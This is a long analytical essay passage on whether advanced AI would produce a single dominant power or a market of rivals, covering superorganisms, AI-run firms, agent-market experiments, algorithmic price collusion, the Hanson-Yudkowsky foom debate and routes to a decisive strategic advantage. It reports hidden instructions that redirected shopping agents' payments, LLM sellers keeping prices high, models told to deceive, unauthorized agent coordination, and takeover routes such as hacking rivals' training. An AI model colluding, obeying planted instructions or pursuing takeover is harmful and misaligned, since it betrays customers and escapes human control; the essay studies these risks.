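
Countries that banned superorganisms might not be able to keep their bans for long, because they could fall behind economically and face enemies with much less fear of war. Shulman imagines a first strike that would completely destroy a rival but provoke retaliation that killed 90 percent of the attacker's inhabitants. If the attackers were individualists, each would face a 90 percent chance of death. A superorganism could regard the losses as ordinary deletions and replace its members as it built new hardware.

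### Hanson's reply

Hanson answered Shulman in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He suspected that Shulman thought of values as a small file, which a large mind could store in every part using almost no resources. Hanson doubted that values separate so easily from the rest of a mind. When the parts of a large system adapt to different circumstances, their values may change too, and finding and removing the differences could take a lot of resources.

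He also pointed out that larger groups have usually shared values less. The parts of one animal's brain share values more fully than the members of a family or species do, and the members of a team or firm share them more fully than those of a nation. Coordination can be very valuable, especially in war, but it's much less clear how far it depends on shared values. Even agents with identical values can coordinate badly. If more sharing did more good than harm, organizations whose members share values might become somewhat larger, but that is no reason to expect one to cover the world.

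Hanson objected to repeatedly copying one emulation mainly because it would reduce innovation. Copies that do different jobs learn different things, and there may be no easy way to combine everything they learn in one mind. A superorganism that kept a single version would have to choose the best all-rounder, who might be worse at each task than the best specialist. Evolution has long shaped people to fit into loyal teams, so selecting for even more loyalty would probably weaken other traits, such as mental agility.

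Hanson thought that property, contracts and trade could easily provide most of the gains Shulman described. Farmers have long faced starvation if their land produced too little, and efficient farmers have often displaced others, without any of them belonging to a superorganism. An emulation could agree, before being copied, that its copy would start with certain resources and end when it could no longer pay to live. It could accept such a deal without being devoted to a group. Emulations would also need property rights to protect themselves from theft or enslavement by copies of other people. Once those rights existed, applying them among copies of the same person would take little extra effort.

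In an addendum, Hanson accepted that one intensely trained emulation might supply all the workers for some range of tasks. Such copies would find it easier to share values and could coordinate a bit better, but he saw no particular reason for this to produce much more coordination on larger scales. (Groups of copies of one person, which he calls clans, have a large part in his later work on emulations.)

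The argument from contracts is strong for ordinary work, because a court could enforce an agreement to end a copy after a day. It is weaker in the cases Shulman emphasized, where formal legal methods are unavailable. Individualists would not reliably accept 90 percent casualties under any contract, and a court cannot stop piracy in a country that refuses to recognise its rulings. The historical pattern is also less informative than it looks, because neither animals nor human organizations could copy their members exactly or restore earlier versions of them.

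### AI workers who share their employer's goals

Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, applied similar reasoning to AI systems that aren't emulations. A company could staff itself entirely with AI systems that try to do what its chief executive wants, and so avoid nearly all the costs of employees having different goals, such as audits, office politics and hidden information. Unlike the mergers Dai had described earlier, this doesn't require anyone to write down a utility function.

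Dai thinks organizations of AI copies with shared goals could grow larger than superorganisms made of emulations. The best emulations for different jobs would be copies of different people, so an organization would have to choose between the best workers and workers with the same values. Copies of an AI, by contrast, might specialize while keeping their common goals. This answers Hanson only if an AI's skills can change without affecting its goals, and he doubted that this was true of large minds in general.

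Mergers between monopolies could bring a further gain. Suppose a steel monopoly can make another tonne for 10 but charges 16, and a machine maker could use the tonne to earn 13. The machine maker won't buy it, although it would be worth 3 more than it costs to make. If the two companies merged, the steel division could charge the machine division 10, and the tonne would be made and used. Dai saw no reason, considering output alone, why copies of one AI shouldn't control everything. But he also called his argument a possible cautionary tale, because many intellectuals had once predicted from theory that central planning would outperform markets.

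Another economy of scale doesn't depend on shared goals. As Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many* explains, a developer with twice as much compute can run twice as many copies of a model and also train a more efficient one, so output more than doubles if prices stay the same. This favours large AI developers, but they don't need to run every other business to benefit, since they can rent one model to thousands of separate companies.

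*What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, uses Google as an example, though Patel was only 25 percent sure that his picture was roughly right. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can't directly oversee 200,000 employees, but copies of an AI version of him could replace the company's 30,000 middle managers, review every change to its code and handle every negotiation. A central "mega-Sundar" would send out specialized copies and reabsorb what they learned. The company could also duplicate whole teams that had worked well together.

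Patel expects these copies to communicate by passing each other the internal representations of their neural networks, with almost no misunderstanding. He adds in a note that some kind of discrete language might still be useful, because it forces the sender to compress information into an insight. In the company he imagines, the conflict of interest between management and shareholders would be worse than it is today, because the AI management would know everything about the business while the shareholders would know as little as they do now.

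### Problems that shared goals leave

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, commented under Dai's post that he had difficulty in large companies because the company's plan was too large and complex for him to understand easily, not because he wanted something different from the company. Copies with identical goals could have the same difficulty.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge is more optimistic about communication. In *Is Endogenous Exploration Sufficient* (2026), he argues that greater bandwidth would gradually let a central system gather the detailed local knowledge that Hayek thought planners couldn't use. Distant parts of the system would pool information more slowly than nearby ones, but all could follow the same high-level values.

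Communication alone doesn't solve the problem of diverging copies. Deleting copies before their values change also deletes what they have learned since the last save. Reabsorbing their knowledge, as mega-Sundar would, preserves that learning but might also bring back changed goals. An organization would have to inspect what it reabsorbed, which is some of the internal work that shared goals were supposed to remove.

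Management also has to decide which new ideas to fund. Large firms rarely develop start-ups as well as the outside economy does. Millidge attributes much of this to conflicting interests. A new business may take customers from an old one, and the parent firm is reluctant to give the founders the large ownership stakes that motivate them. Shared goals could remove both obstacles. A harder problem is that most good ideas for start-ups look bad at first, so somebody has to keep funding projects that management's best judgement would reject. A founder turned down by one investor can try another, but in an organization of identical copies the next manager will probably refuse for the same reason.

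Millidge suggests that a singleton could maintain several evaluators with different standards and pursue some ideas it believed were bad. It could also avoid the waste of many firms trying the same hopeless idea. He leans toward thinking that a singleton could explore ideas as well as a decentralized economy, but reaches no definite conclusion.

When many copies share an error, the resulting failure can also be much larger. Suppose 100 firms each choose a battery design, and each has a 5 percent chance of choosing one that catches fire. If the choices are independent, about five firms will fail, and the other 95 can supply their customers and learn from the mistake. If one mind chooses for all 100 factories, the expected number of failures is still five, but there is a 5 percent chance that every factory fails at once. Separate ownership helps less if all the firms take advice from the same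 AI model.

Outside competition checks an organization's judgement. In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, the essayist Gwern Branwen compares a firm in a market to a two-level learning system. Inside the firm, managers use quick measures, such as the number of daily users, which help them plan but may mislead them. Outside it, profits and losses provide a slow test that the firm can't redefine. Bankruptcy is a very crude signal, since a firm may have made billions of decisions before it fails and can't tell which ones ruined it. It can also take decades, as it did for the retailer Sears. But it limits how long a firm can continue with a mistaken plan. Patel relies on this argument when he says one "gigafirm" isn't inevitable.

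Branwen argues that selection among today's firms is fairly weak because successful firms can't reproduce themselves. A new division may have none of the qualities that made its parent successful. AI firms could copy their workers and methods exactly, so good practices would spread much faster. But if the best firm's copies took over every industry, no independent firms would be left to compare them with.

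A single owner could try to recreate competition internally. Dai proposed running each division much like a separate company, with its own accounts, and closing divisions whose losses outweighed their benefits to the rest of the organization. Shah replied that each division might become the only producer in its field, leaving the owner with no alternative even if the division was inefficient.

Branwen describes a DeepMind experiment in internal competition, in which researchers trained 30 AI agents to play capture the flag. The agents learned from points they earned during matches, and the training program also replaced agents that did badly with altered copies of better ones. One designer controlled both the learning and the replacement, so this kind of selection doesn't require separate owners, though it does need a reliable score, which the game provided. An organization that ran the whole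 economy could check whether its bridges stood up, but it would find it harder to learn whether people would have preferred that it build something else.

### A larger firm or a whole economy

In the example based on Coase's theory, shared goals made the firm ten times larger. An economy with a million transactions would then have room for 500 such firms instead of 5,000. For one firm to absorb them all, the millionth transaction would have to cost no more than 5 to organize, which requires the term 0.02n to fall to 0.000004n, a 5,000-fold reduction. Coase also expected organizing costs to rise as a firm's transactions became more varied, and a firm that makes everything has the most varied transactions possible.

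Governments could stop the process earlier or take it over. Shah notes that the law already prevents some monopolies from merging, and he thinks full centralization is more likely to come from a government than from a company. Dai expects some countries to put all their productive resources under one AI, and others to follow or lose influence. Shah agrees that military competition would create pressure to centralize. But he points out that without military competition, a less efficient country doesn't disappear, so economic competition may select for centralization only weakly.

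Even a firm that produced everything would not be a singleton if a state could still overrule it. The firm might have millions of shareholders, and it would sell to customers with different wants. Coase noted that some retailing costs would remain as long as consumers could choose what to buy. He thought these costs could conceivably become so high that people would accept rations instead.

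## How today's AI agents coordinate in experiments

The arguments about trade, mergers and giant firms rest mostly on theory, but researchers can now watch language models trade, set prices, work in teams and read each other's programs. Hadfield and Koh warn against relying on such results, because economists know little even about current models and what they know may not hold for the next generation. The best model in one 2024 test of strategic economic reasoning scored only 33 percent better than guessing, though newer models would probably score higher. Small differences between AI agents and people can also grow into large ones when many agents interact.

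### Agents that buy and sell

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market in which each customer has an AI agent that shops for them and each business has one that responds on its behalf. In the larger version, 100 customers choose among 300 restaurants or building contractors. Each customer wants one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating. The customer's agent starts without information on which businesses offer the extras or what they charge, so it has to search and ask.

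An order satisfies the customer only if it includes everything they wanted. A complete order is worth twice the average price of its items, so a customer who pays $20 for items that usually cost $20 gains $20. If the customer wanted outdoor seating and the restaurant has none, the order is worth nothing and the customer loses $20. The researchers added up these gains and losses across all customers and ran each experiment five times.

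The results bear on Hayek's argument about scattered knowledge, because each restaurant's agent knew about the seating, the customer's agent knew what the customer wanted, and they could combine this knowledge by talking. When the shopping agents searched for themselves, the leading commercial models did better than a simple rule of buying from the cheapest business with the right menu. When the researchers gave each shopping agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total.

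The agents were much worse at comparing offers. Depending on the model and the kind of business, they accepted the first proposal they received 60 to 100 percent of the time, and they almost never chose the third. A business would therefore gain more by answering quickly than by cutting its price. Customers' total gains also fell when the number of search results rose from three to 100, by 4 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 set to minimal reasoning, and 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.

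Some businesses cheated by adding fake awards, invented reviews or hidden instructions to their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of this, but GPT-4o and two small open models did not, and hidden instructions often led them to send all their payments to the business that cheated.

Bansal and colleagues attribute customers' losses to the agents' mistakes, not to conflicts between an agent's goals and its customer's. A superintelligent shopper would presumably wait for a second offer, so these failures are weak evidence against markets among advanced AI systems. The successes are also weak evidence for such markets, because the researchers generated the menus and prices in advance and the simulation handled every payment. The agents only had to find good offers in a market whose prices and property rights were already set. The agents also had no chance to learn from one purchase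 to the next.

Real commerce offers less evidence so far. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) mentions two cases. Anthropic's Project Vend let its model Claude set prices in a small shop, and Delta Air Lines announced that it uses generative AI to set some of its domestic fares. In both, an AI system sells to people, so neither tests how AI agents would deal with each other.

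### Sellers that keep prices high

The Foresight Institute expects AI systems in a market to hold each other in check. Sellers usually do this by undercutting each other's prices, but AI sellers may learn not to.

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), two language models set prices for competing products over 300 periods. Each unit costs 1 to make. If each seller chose its best price given the other's, both would charge 1.47 and earn about 22 per period. A single owner of both products would charge 1.92 and earn about 34 per period on each.

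Suppose both sellers charge 1.92 and one then cuts its price to 1.65. Under the experiment's demand formula, it earns about 41 that period, a gain of 7, while its rival earns about 20. But if the rival responds by charging 1.47 from then on, the first seller can do no better than charge 1.47 too, and it earns over 11 less in every later period than if both had kept the high price. Two sellers who expect this response can keep prices high without making an agreement.

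The researchers told each seller, a copy of GPT-4, to maximize long-run profit. They didn't tell it to cooperate or that its rival was an AI, and the sellers could communicate only through their prices. The researchers tested two sets of instructions in 21 runs each, and both led to prices above the competitive level. Sellers whose instructions only repeated the profit goal earned close to monopoly profits. Sellers whose instructions mentioned that lower prices usually increase sales charged about 1.69 on average, roughly halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices. A user who read both versions would probably not guess that one costs customers much more than the other.

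To find out why, the researchers reset the runs to early periods and replaced the notes the models had written for themselves. A note about avoiding price wars raised the next price by about 0.04 on average, and a note about undercutting lowered it by about as much. The models' attempts to avoid price wars therefore explain part of their behaviour, though perhaps not much of it.

The tendency has persisted through at least two years of progress in AI. Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, using the first set of instructions, and found an average price of 1.79. They also found low bids in auctions. Two bidders who value an item equally and compete fully should make no profit, but bidders told that lower bids mean higher profits made an average profit of 11.5 percent of the item's value.

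Keppo and colleagues tested whether sellers who differ can also keep prices high. They used DeepSeek-R1, an open model, and made some sellers patient and others short-sighted by telling them to maximize profit over longer or shorter periods.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient sellers | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more data on its rival's past prices | 7% |
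| One language model, one simpler learning algorithm that keeps learning | 8% |
| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient sellers | 36% |
| Four patient sellers | 11% |
| Five patient sellers | 3% |

Most differences between the sellers brought prices down, but a difference in model size did not. The larger model set the high price and the smaller one followed, although they took longer to settle on it. Three sellers kept prices even higher than two did, and high prices largely disappeared only when there were five.

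The two teams' findings on patience differ somewhat. Fish and colleagues told GPT-4 sellers that earlier profit was always preferable to later profit, and the average price hardly changed. But the short-sighted sellers in the later study priced competitively when they faced each other. The model or the exact wording may explain the difference, which is a reason not to rely heavily on any one percentage.

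Some evidence also comes from real prices. Keppo and colleagues cite research by Assad and others on German petrol stations, where pricing algorithms raised margins only when all the local competitors had adopted them. Stations began using these algorithms around 2017, before modern language models.

Sellers can also coordinate on things other than price. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), models chose how much of several goods to sell and divided the markets between them. Fish and colleagues mention a 2026 experiment by Andon Labs in which models used direct communication to collude. In August 2026, the AI evaluation organization METR reported that hundreds of agents had coordinated without authorization in an evaluation unrelated to commerce.

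The pricing experiments bear on Yudkowsky's claim that sufficiently intelligent agents can act as one. Two sellers who charge the monopoly price treat customers much as a single firm would, but their goals remain separate. Each keeps its own profits and would earn more for a period by undercutting the other, and they coordinate only on price. The experiments are better evidence that a market among AI systems can serve its customers badly than that it will become a singleton.

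It is also hard to know whether greater intelligence would make collusion easier or harder. Smarter sellers could detect a secret discount sooner and punish it more precisely, which would make collusion easier. Smarter buyers could organize boycotts or start rival firms, but the experiments had no buyers who could do either and no way for a new seller to enter. Current models may also avoid price wars partly because their training texts describe price wars as harmful, though Fish and colleagues leave the cause open. A superintelligent system that worked out its own strategy might not avoid them.

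### A proposal for separate agent markets

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, propose a way to limit the damage when AI agents' markets go wrong. They use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets where AI agents trade with one another. Such an economy can arise by accident or by design, and its boundary with the human economy can be more or less permeable. They expect one to arise by accident, with a boundary so permeable that AI agents would in effect be joining the existing economy.

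They would prefer people to design it. For example, agents might use their own currency, which people could exchange for ordinary money only under supervision. If two people's assistants are trying to book the same holiday apartment, one could let the other have it in return for some of this currency, then spend the currency on a request that matters more to its user. Auctions could divide scarce resources, and "mission economies" could direct many agents toward a public goal.

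Tomašev and colleagues base their case for a boundary partly on the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading is thought to have made share prices collapse suddenly. They also cite early studies in which more capable AI assistants negotiated better deals for their users, so a market among assistants might favour people who can afford the best ones.

The paper proposes separate markets but does not show that they would work. It acknowledges that a completely sealed economy would be useless, and that no single party controls how permeable the boundary is. Every firm that connects its agents to ordinary customers weakens the boundary a little, and may profit from it. Superintelligent agents would presumably also be better than current ones at finding ways around the boundary.

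### Teams with and without a coordinator

Agents in a market work for different principals, but agents on one team share a task, so teams are a better test of whether a central planner or scattered decision-makers process information more effectively.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In a centralized team, a coordinator assigns the work and checks the results. In a decentralized team, members talk directly to each other. In an independent team, agents work alone and their answers are combined at the end. A hybrid team has both a coordinator and direct contact between members. The researchers tested 260 combinations of team, task and model, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. Each combination had the same tools, instructions and computing budget.

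No structure was best at everything. On financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, centralized teams scored 81 percent higher than a single agent (for example, about 72 percent of tasks solved instead of 40 percent). Decentralized teams were best at searching the web, where they beat the single agent by 9 percent. On planning tasks in a game, where each step depends on earlier ones, every kind of team scored 39 to 70 percent lower than a single agent.

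Teams have to condense what each member knows into messages, which use up part of the computing budget. Kim and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that agents' pictures of their situation overlapped by only 34 percent after ten interactions. Members of an organization of copies can likewise come to believe different things, even if they share the same goal. A coordinator helped limit mistakes, which multiplied about fourfold in centralized teams but about 17-fold among independent agents, whose work nobody checked.

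The researchers' statistical model correctly predicted the best structure for 87 percent of the cases they had held back, but explained only about 37 percent of the variation in performance. *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) treats central and decentralized control as two ends of a range and also concludes that the best point on it depends on the task.

These results are most relevant to how one organization, or a singleton, should arrange its own work. They suggest that it should sometimes let its parts coordinate among themselves, as the argument from shadow prices also implied. They don't compare a singleton with a market, because the members of a decentralized team own nothing, pay nobody and have no separate goals.

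It is unclear whether the pattern would hold for superintelligent systems. Extra agents tended to make results worse once a single agent could solve more than 45 percent of the tasks. But people would give better models harder tasks, so those models would not necessarily need fewer other agents. The computing budget was also fixed, so adding an agent left less for each of the others. A growing economy can add computers along with agents, so the drawbacks of dividing work might be smaller there than in these tests.

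### Programs that read each other

The last group of experiments concerns whether AI systems can make binding agreements by inspecting each other's code. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes an early attempt, a 2013 tournament in which programs could read their opponents' source code before playing the Prisoner's Dilemma. Analysing the code was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored it, and the organizers of a later tournament gave programs a safe way to simulate their opponents instead.

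Language models are much better at reading programs. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models 239 programs that people had written for repeated versions of the game and asked them to predict whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88 percent of the time, and about 84 percent of the time when the researchers replaced every meaningful name in the code with a meaningless one. It had evidently worked out much of the logic without depending on the names. Models made more mistakes about programs that acted partly at random.

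The researchers then had copies of another model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. Each program could read its opponent's code and played ten rounds. Each model then saw the other's program and could submit a new one. This cycle happened ten times per run, with ten runs for each pairing. Besides the Prisoner's Dilemma, the models played a coin-collecting game, because they had probably learned the Dilemma's best-known strategies from texts about it.

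Some models were told only to maximize their score, others to do so without deception, and others to deceive when it helped. In their programs, the models told not to deceive often copied their opponent's approach, while those told to deceive tried to exploit their opponents more often and were the only ones to use feints. But the deceptive models didn't score much better than their opponents.

This supports part of the theory of merging, since it suggests that agents who can read each other's commitments are harder to cheat. But the models could read only the short programs, not the neural networks that wrote them, so a network that planned to defect later could still submit an honest program. Each commitment also lasted only ten rounds. The experimenters made sure that the program a model submitted was the one that ran, whereas two superintelligent systems with armies would have to verify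 that themselves.

An 88 percent success rate may also be too low for a permanent merger, where a party could lose everything through one mistake. Some misreadings do less harm because they only make an agent too suspicious. Superintelligent systems would surely read short programs better than o4-mini does, but they would also have to read each other, and each would be much harder to read than any of the 239 programs.

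## Whether one system could outgrow all its rivals

AI systems that can't trust each other enough to merge may stay separate, but one of them could still end the market without the others' agreement by becoming stronger than all of them combined. A decisive strategic advantage, another of Bostrom's terms, is a lead large enough to take control of the world against all opposition. The company with the best AI doesn't have this advantage if other companies and governments could stop it by acting together.

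In *Singletons Rule OK*, a November 2008 blog post, Yudkowsky defined a winner-take-all technology as one that tends to give some local entity the option of becoming a singleton. That entity's goals determine whether it takes the option and how it then treats everyone else.

Even a brief advantage could have permanent effects. Bostrom noted that an agency with a decisive lead could use it to keep others from catching up, especially in the technologies most important to its security. With good enough surveillance, it might also prevent any internal challenge from forming.

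### The 2008 debate

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts in which the two argued about whether one AI system could outgrow all its rivals. "Foom" is their word for an AI improving itself very fast.

Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, whose tools help improve one another. It keeps the best improvements to itself until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. The nearest real case he knew of was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who saw by 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the tools didn't make the team radically more productive, even at improving tools, and the team broke up after Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of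 small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's tools had not changed the most important part, the human brains doing the inventing. An AI that could redesign itself would improve its own ability to make improvements. He compared this to a pile of uranium, in which the same process always goes on, but adding enough uranium makes each fission set off more than one other. A slowly improving AI might pass a similar threshold just by taking over poorly defended computers or renting more. Our ancestors' brains took about five million years to grow fivefold, whereas an AI that succeeded might spread onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes.

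Hanson expected improvements to spread. Competitors copy the leader when information leaks and they share standards, and a firm that buys from others passes some of its gains on to them. He thought this was why farming and industry had produced much less lopsided results than the origin of life, where one form seems to have eliminated every other. Yudkowsky agreed that these factors mattered, but he expected AI systems to have trouble trading what they learned. If two systems of different design each formed a concept of an apple, they would in effect be thinking in different languages. Hanson replied that new technologies nearly always start in many incompatible versions and then converge on standards, and that loners who start from scratch rarely beat groups who share.

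Both men got details wrong about how AI would develop. Hanson called it "pure fantasy" that feeding raw data into the right architecture would produce human-level intelligence, but language models learn most of what they know from raw text. Yudkowsky expected progress to come from deep insights into intelligence and rejected neural networks. Hanson looks closer to the truth on trade. Many companies build models to similar designs, and the models can exchange much of what they know in plain English, although a skill stored in one network's parameters can't simply be transferred to another.

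They disagreed most about speed. As Hanson understood the argument, an AI could go from unimportant to able to take over the world in about a week. He estimated that this would take sixty doublings of its capability, or one every 2.8 hours. He found this speed the hardest part to believe, and the rest of the argument depended on it, because the AI had to grow too fast for other teams to catch up or react.

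Yudkowsky replied that he expected some years of slower progress first, after which an AI might become between a hundred and a million times more capable before it acquired advanced nanotechnology, and grow further after that. He said the argument would still hold if the fast phase took two years. Hanson pointed out that if people noticed the AI after one year, they would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought keeping a project secure for two years would be difficult but "hardly unheard-of". Such growth is easier to believe over two years than over one week, but the two-year version depends much more on secrecy.

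### What a four-month lead is worth

Suppose two projects grow in exactly the same way, but one is four months behind. If capability doubles every D months, the leader is always ahead by a factor of

2^(4/D).

If two systems follow the same exponential growth path and one is four months ahead, the leader is 1.26 times as capable as its rival if capability doubles every year, 16 times if it doubles every month, and about 165,000 times if it doubles every week. In each case the ratio stays the same for as long as the growth continues. Compound growth alone therefore doesn't increase the leader's relative advantage over a rival that is growing in the same way, though it does leave behind anyone who isn't growing, which might include most people and governments.

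Yudkowsky used compound interest to explain self-improvement, but he didn't expect growth to stay that steady. He thought that an AI working on itself would either run out of useful improvements or speed up, and that anything in between would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate. A simple equation covers all of these cases:

dC/dt = kCᵖ.

Here C is capability, and p measures how strongly capability speeds up its own growth. If p is 1, growth is exponential. The table compares p = 1 with a lower and a higher value. The leader starts with a capability of 1 and initially grows at a rate that would double its capability in a year if the rate stayed constant. The follower starts from the same point four months later.

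| Leader's capability divided by follower's | After 4 months | After 12 months | After 16 months | After 17 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower than exponential (p = ½) | 1.24 | 1.20 | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| Exponential (p = 1) | 1.26 | 1.26 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| Faster than exponential (p = 2) | 1.30 | 1.75 | 4.0 | 13.8 |

In the last row, the formula gives the leader infinite capability soon after the 17th month. A real system would reach the limits of its hardware and energy, and the follower would reach the same limits about four months later. The leader would therefore be enormously stronger for a few months, and would have to use its advantage in that time.

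The two also disagreed about which row was realistic. Hanson thought that dozens of factors speed each other up in any economy, and that together they nearly always produce exponential growth, with rare jumps to a faster rate. In his view, a formula that includes only two of those factors can easily predict an explosion. Yudkowsky argued that evolution had produced human intelligence without needing exponentially more time for each step, so returns probably don't diminish sharply below the human level. He also thought people's many obvious mental flaws left plenty of room for improvement above that level. Hanson answered that a person can notice flaws in a mind without knowing how to build one, just as he could tell a car's bumper was too heavy without knowing how to make a car.

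The evidence since then is mixed. Developers of language models have to multiply the resources they put into training to get each further constant reduction in error, which suggests diminishing returns. But METR found accelerating growth in the length of tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take skilled people. *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, puts the doubling time at about 196 days since 2019 but only 89 days since 2024. A four-month lead would mean handling tasks about 1.5 times as long at the first rate and 2.6 times as long at the second. The case in the last row of the table would produce a shrinking doubling time, but so could spending on AI that rises each year. It is still unknown how much AI systems would improve themselves with fixed resources.

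The two projects may grow at different rates, particularly if the leader keeps its discoveries secret. If the leader doubles every 10 months and the follower every 12, the ratio between them doubles only once every five years. Yudkowsky called technologies like this steep, meaning that one project will eventually dominate if nobody shares discoveries, but none will if everyone does. With smoother technologies, no project wins everything even without sharing. With technologies that have what he called upward cliffs, a single discovery lets one project take over even if everyone had shared everything until the day before. He thought nanotechnology was probably steep and that AI had cliffs.

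### Turning a lead into control

A leader has to turn better AI into power over its rivals before they reach the same point. Training a new model now commonly takes three to six months, so a four-month lead may allow only one new generation of models. If an AI could make useful changes to itself every week without being retrained, the same lead would allow 17 rounds of improvement, though 17 tiny improvements may add up to less than one good new model.

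Thinking faster also does little to speed up the construction of power stations and chip factories. A leader that had to win elections or earn enough money to buy up the world's chips would probably need years. Breaking into its rivals' computers could be much quicker. The leader could delete their models, or introduce small errors into their training that nobody would find for months. Success would depend on how much easier it is to attack a computer system than to defend one, and the defenders would have AI systems nearly as good as the attacker's.

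Good computer security would help protect everyone from a hostile leader, but it could also keep a well-meaning leader from disabling a dangerous rival.

Yudkowsky described a more exotic route, in which an AI orders a few proteins by mail and uses them to start building molecular factories. Hanson replied that this assumed a great deal of intelligence, since a week-old machine that had done nothing else visible in the world would have to know how to build an industry more powerful than everyone else's combined. Yudkowsky's argument therefore depends on the AI being extraordinarily good at biology and engineering as well as AI research, though Hanson's objection doesn't prove that an AI couldn't be.

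### Coalitions against the leader

Even without a sudden takeover, a leading system might use its greater resources to grow faster until nobody could resist it. In strategy games about building empires, the largest empire usually snowballs against computer opponents, but often doesn't against people, because they see what is happening and join forces. European states also formed alliances against Louis XIV and Napoleon.

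Superintelligent rivals would presumably see the danger at least as clearly. If strengths add up, a leader that is 1.26 times as strong as each of five rivals can beat any one of them but loses to any two together. To beat all five together, it needs to be more than five times as strong as each. In the faster-than-exponential example, five followers could still stop the leader after 16 months, when it is 4.0 times as strong as each of them. A month later it is 13.8 times as strong, and they can no longer stop it.

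Coalitions are therefore a good reason to expect several powers to survive if growth is exponential or slower and the leads are short. They help much less against a very fast rise, or one that the leader manages to conceal. As in other alliances, each member would like the others to do the fighting, and the leader can offer one of them a share of the winnings to stay out of it.

Rivals' strengths may not add up. Yudkowsky observed that four chimpanzees don't make one human, and he doubted that a thousand scientists who read and talk to each other could match a single mind that had read everything and could connect it all. Adding strengths together works fairly well for missiles and factories, but badly if the contest is to be first to invent something that makes the missiles useless.

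If coalitions hold, two blocs might settle into a long standoff, spending heavily on arms and hardly trading. Their members could also end the standoff with a treaty strong enough to form a singleton, without any one system having outgrown the rest.

### Why rivals might strike first

A country that can't keep up with the leader may decide to attack while it still can. Miller, Peterson and Duettmann, writing for the Foresight Institute, warn of such a first strike. Several countries have nuclear weapons, and a mistaken belief that a rival was about to take over would give any of them the same reason to attack as a correct one.

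Suppose a government values the present situation at 100, life under a rival's AI at 10, and the aftermath of a war at 30. If it expects a takeover with probability p, waiting is worth 100 − 90p, so it prefers war once p is above about 78 percent. If it could stop the rival by sabotaging some data centres, an outcome it values at 70, it would do so once p was above one third. Limited attacks are therefore likely to come earlier than all-out war, though they could still lead to it.

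The numbers also depend on what the government thinks the AI will do. If the government values life under the AI at 80, it would never choose the war, even if it were certain the AI would take over. Yudkowsky hoped for an AI like this, one that would act on what humanity as a whole would want after careful reflection. Its designers would be barred from giving it their own political views.

Hanson doubted that the rest of the world would see it that way. He had warned that a total war exists whenever a large enough group believes it does, because each side then refuses to share technology or cooperate. He worried that talk of winner-take-all AI could help start one. Yudkowsky thought "total war" was an absurd description of writing a computer program, and said that he cooperated with the world every time he went shopping. Hanson answered that a human stepping on an ant without much effort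 might look like total war to the ant. He added that the human would be in trouble if he announced his plan and had greatly underestimated the ant.

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed less than this suggests, since Hanson said he might well join Yudkowsky's coalition if he accepted the assumptions about how fast AI would grow. But Hanson's warning is strongest if those assumptions are wrong, because a project that announces a takeover it can't achieve may provoke a war and still not become a singleton.

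The danger of a first strike is a good reason not to bid for supremacy, but it doesn't show that a bid would fail. It may encourage a project to hide its progress, which would make other governments more suspicious. A world with many AI powers would also face this danger. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay that mostly favours such a world, lists as one of its risks that individual AI powers might keep attempting takeovers. Any attempt that the others found credible would give them the same reason to strike.

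### The trend toward larger political units

In Bostrom's extrapolation, social organization grows from hunter-gatherer bands to nation states and international bodies, and then to a singleton, without any one system racing ahead. He suggested that support for the last step, to a single world order, might build gradually as global problems became more obvious, or suddenly after a catastrophe. The League of Nations and the United Nations were each founded after a world war.

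Political units have grown larger over thousands of years, but that is weak evidence that they will eventually unite under a world government. Small groups often united to defend themselves against other groups, and a world government would have no outsiders to defend against. The trend has also reversed. The United Nations had 51 founding members and now has 193, largely because empires broke up. Most international bodies can't overrule their member states, so they are better evidence of states cooperating than of states merging. And a process that took millennia is a poor guide to whether an AI could get ahead of everyone in a few months.

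### What a close race shows

OpenAI once seemed to be years ahead, but several laboratories now train models of roughly similar strength. A close race makes a decisive advantage harder to get because the leader has less time to use its lead. Some people who fear a singleton might therefore conclude that racing is good, but racing also leaves every project less time to make its AI safe.

The winner-take-all view also predicts a close race. If developers believe that whoever builds superintelligence first will control the future, they will spend whatever they can to keep up. We therefore can't infer from the number of competitors today whether there will be several powers afterwards.

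The laboratories are so close partly because ideas leak. Researchers change jobs and publish papers, and anyone can study how a released model behaves. A laboratory that kept its best model for its own research would cut off much of this flow to its rivals while continuing to learn from them. It would be like Yudkowsky's treaty member who withdraws to build up private advantages. The race might still look close from outside, because outsiders would be comparing only released models.

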